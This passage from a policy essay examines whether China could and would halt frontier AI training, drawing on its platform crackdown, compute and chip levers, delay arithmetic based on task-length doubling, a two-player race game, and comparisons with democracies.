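The controls that the state already uses on AI developers mostly come too late, after a model has been trained. The system for filing models with the state grew out of an algorithm registry. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) takes the registry as a sign that Beijing thinks it can track and evaluate huge numbers of algorithms. The registry also gives officials experience and contacts inside companies. Filing can also be a serious burden. When the developer Zhipu applied to list in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of complying with half a dozen or more sets of AI rules, according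 to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). But a laboratory does not have to file a model that it trains for its own use.

Restricting funding would be a weak way to stop the richest developers. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for training with revenue from their other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. A start-up that depends on a share offering or on state-backed investors would be much easier to stop.

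Electricity and chips are the strongest levers because no laboratory can train a large model without them. State-owned companies run China's power grid, and a large training run uses a lot of power in a few places, so officials could probably shut one down within hours. Washington controls part of the chip supply. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. Scarce chips make a halt easier to enforce because there are fewer large sites to watch, but they also make Beijing more reluctant to leave any chips idle.

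The platform cases gave officials little practice at halting a company's operations, since Ant, Didi and the game companies all kept serving their existing customers. Only the tutoring ban closed an industry. Halting one laboratory would be easier than enforcing that ban in one respect, because officials would have to watch a few data centres instead of more than 100,000 tutoring businesses.

A lasting halt would need more than one order. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, says they would have to ban training above a set amount of computation, restrict research that could make the limit useless, and check that other countries were complying. People could go on using existing models, so the immediate loss would be smaller than it first appears. Alibaba and ByteDance would keep their current chatbots and lose only future ones above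 the limit.

Laboratories might also try to evade a limit. *Local detours on a narrow path* imagines one that trains several models below the threshold on grey-market chips and then merges them into a far more capable model. How well this would work is uncertain, but the essay is right that a threshold is useful only if inspectors can see the chips.

China has some of the groundwork for stricter rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that 17 leading companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that can trigger restrictions on further development if a model crosses them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that the government already has the tools to make companies adopt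 published safety policies. It also reports that none of the leading Chinese companies had published one, and that DeepSeek had released the weights of its v3.2 model without documented safety testing. Beijing's powers are good evidence that it could act, but it has not used them to impose even this modest requirement, which counts against its willingness to do so.

### What a delay would cost

Platform companies change their business over years. AI models improve much faster, so the same delay by officials could matter far more. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months.

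A year contains three doublings, so a year of tolerance means an eightfold increase. A model that could manage a one-hour task at the start would have a successor that could manage a full working day:

1 hour → 2 hours → 4 hours → 8 hours

The five years between JD.com's complaint about Alibaba and SAMR's case would contain 15 doublings, a 32,768-fold increase. The table also includes a pace half as fast, in case progress slows.

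| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 107 days (SAMR's case against Alibaba) | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 5 years (JD.com's complaint to SAMR's case) | About 33,000 times | About 180 times |

The largest number is not a forecast. A one-hour task multiplied by 32,768 would take a person about 16 years of full-time work, and the tests behind the trend contain nothing like that. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

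- The doubling continues at a steady rate for the whole period.
- Chinese laboratories keep pace with the best models anywhere, despite having fewer advanced chips.
- Longer tasks mean more danger. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where a long sequence of steps has to succeed, but it is less clear for other harms.
- Officials would be as slow with AI as they were with Alibaba.

The last assumption is probably too pessimistic. The CAC moved quickly on generative AI, and much of the delay over Alibaba came from unwillingness to act on exclusive deals that regulators already knew about.

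Beijing could also know about a general risk without knowing that a particular laboratory has built something dangerous. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests that local officials might delay inspections or filter what they report, because a successful AI company brings them growth and prestige. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported air pollution emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The inspections worked, but Beijing first had to realise that the local figures were false.

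Zhang expects China's leaders to learn late about problems with AI too, and she told The Strategist that waiting makes it harder to change course. Delay matters especially for AI because containing a model after training is much harder than stopping it beforehand, and requires a much larger system of control. *The Closing Window* explains that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor how people use it, even on small clusters of chips.

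### Loyalty and safety

The crackdown contains much more evidence of the state punishing companies for disobedience than of it restricting them because their products are dangerous. The table separates these two reasons.

| | The laboratory obeys | The laboratory defies the state |
|---|---|---|
| Its model seems safe | No reason to act | Punishment likely, as with Ma and Didi |
| Its model seems dangerous | The hard case | Punishment likely, whatever leaders think of the danger |

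Applying the lesson of the platform crackdown to AI requires evidence about the hard case, an obedient laboratory with a dangerous model. The laboratory would file its documents, censor its chatbot and share its work with the state. It might even be building the model at the government's request. It would do nothing like Ma's speech or Didi's New York listing.

Tegmark does not distinguish between a leadership losing power to a company that grows too influential and losing it to an AI system that nobody can control. Beijing has reacted strongly to the first threat. Zhang told the podcast that leaders did not want one private entrepreneur to control China's largest financial institution. That fear would lead them to supervise a laboratory more closely, which they could do without slowing its research.

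Two episodes offer some evidence about safety. Officials restricted Ant before it could cause a financial crisis, although they had already learned from peer-to-peer lending that online finance could do harm. The freeze on game licences also affected Tencent, which had voluntarily limited children's play. The state will therefore restrict even obedient companies for reasons other than loyalty, at least when it recognises the harm.

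It is harder to tell whether Chinese leaders recognise the danger from advanced AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that officials have mostly worried about illegal or "unhealthy" content, while an influential minority of scholars has raised the possibility of human extinction. One of them, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested it might have been better never to discover uranium. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* warns that such statements are hard to interpret, because prominent people generally avoid contradicting the party and sometimes speak on its behalf.

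Official statements about safety could also be empty. A commenter on DMMF's *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, who had lived in China for almost a decade, argued that Beijing gave up nothing by showing restraint while it had no advanced AI to restrain. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Chinese laboratories build models close to the best. But Beijing has still not given up a valuable model for safety, which would be much more convincing than official statements.

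Angela Zhang, when asked whether Xi fears AI, said she had no idea what he thought. She inferred that he was probably an optimist because China was developing AI at full speed. The inference is weak because a leader who feared AI might still develop it quickly if he thought a rival would build it anyway.

### Growth and foreign rivals

When Beijing restricted Didi, no American company could take over its passengers. A halt in AI would be different, because a foreign laboratory could continue and pull ahead. The platform cases are therefore weak evidence of whether China would halt AI development while other countries continued.

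AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* uses a simple game to show why the rival's choice matters. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that takes 10 units from each player. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. The table gives the expected result for the player choosing a row.

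| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. Stopping is better by 1 unit if the rival stops, and building is better by 4 units if the rival builds.

The answer depends on the chance of disaster, p. A player who builds alone can expect −1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 9 − 20p, which is above zero only when p is below 45%. If the rival builds too, building brings −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from not building when p is below 90%. With these payoffs, a government would always build if it put the risk below 45%, never build if it put the risk above 90%, and build only if its rival did if it put the risk in between.

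The payoffs are made up, and real governments can talk, spy on each other and change their minds. But the game shows why a government that feared AI might not stop. Unless its leaders thought disaster almost certain, they would also need to believe that the other side was stopping. AI Impacts suggests that China could propose a mutual slowdown. In September 2026, however, Chinese state media dismissed a slowdown led by American companies as self-serving.

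A halt would also have to last. The most intense part of the crackdown lasted about 18 months, and Beijing began to ease it when the economy was in trouble. *A Narrow Path*, the treaty plan that *Local detours on a narrow path* examines, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The crackdown is poor evidence that China would keep a promise for that long, especially if Chinese companies learned to make their own advanced chips and needed less from abroad.

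Some of the controls outlasted the easing, and Ant is still under close financial supervision six years later. A limit on AI training might survive too if it became an ordinary licensing rule. *Local detours on a narrow path* points to civil nuclear power, where Chinese regulators work inside party-led ministries and still accept international inspections. It also suggests the party committees inside companies could oversee safety if the party wanted them to.

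The pandemic may be a better precedent than the crackdown. China kept its strict Covid controls for almost three years, even as economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022 and protests broke out. Its leaders can therefore accept much slower growth for what they regard as public safety. But people could see Covid spreading and killing, whereas there might be no such warning with a dangerous AI model. Zhang told The Cognitive Revolution that governments will probably not cooperate on AI until they have seen what it can do in a contained disaster.

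### Would a democracy do better?

Democratic governments face the same six questions, and courts and lobbying make some of the answers worse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the American technology industry has used competition with China to argue for less regulation. Samm Sacks of the research group New America told its author, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A laboratory trying to avoid a halt could make the same argument, and some officials would sincerely agree.

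A court could also suspend a badly prepared order, as Judge Lin did with most of the measures against Anthropic after 27 days. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow by about 17% in that time. If a court suspended a safety order and then took years to decide the case, the delay could be as long as Beijing's over Alibaba.

Democracies may notice danger sooner because reporters can publish leaks that embarrass the government, employees can take warnings to legislators, and independent experts can say that a favoured company is wrong. Chinese researchers have more freedom to discuss such dangers than outsiders often assume. A contributor to the DMMF discussion who had taught at a Chinese university thought that people there could talk openly about extreme risks from AI but could not criticise the party or its leader. Speaking openly would become harder if the dangerous project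 belonged to the state or had its approval, because a warning about it would also be a criticism of the party.

A delay has two parts, the time to notice and the time to act, and only the total matters. The figures below are invented.

| | Months to notice | Months to act | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed system, fast order | 12 | 1 | 9.5 times |
| Open system, slow courts and lobbying | 3 | 12 | 13.5 times |
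| Open system, emergency order | 3 | 1 | 2 times |

An open political system loses its advantage in noticing dangers if people spend a year arguing about a danger everyone has already noticed. The government may also never act on it. After public warnings about the dangers of AI, the White House reached a voluntary accord and Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

The US government has also shown that it can restrict an AI model within days. In June 2026 it barred everyone except American citizens from using Anthropic's Fable model, two days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy, according to *The Great American Tech "Crackdown" Is Looking Like China's* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI needed the government to approve its customers before it could release a new product. It compares Amodei's essay with Jack Ma's speech but concedes that "things are not that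 bad yet" in America.

The Fable order is closer to a safety halt than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was, because it restricted a model and not just a supplier. But it still concerned who could use a finished model and, like the CAC's filing rules, left the laboratory free to train the next one.
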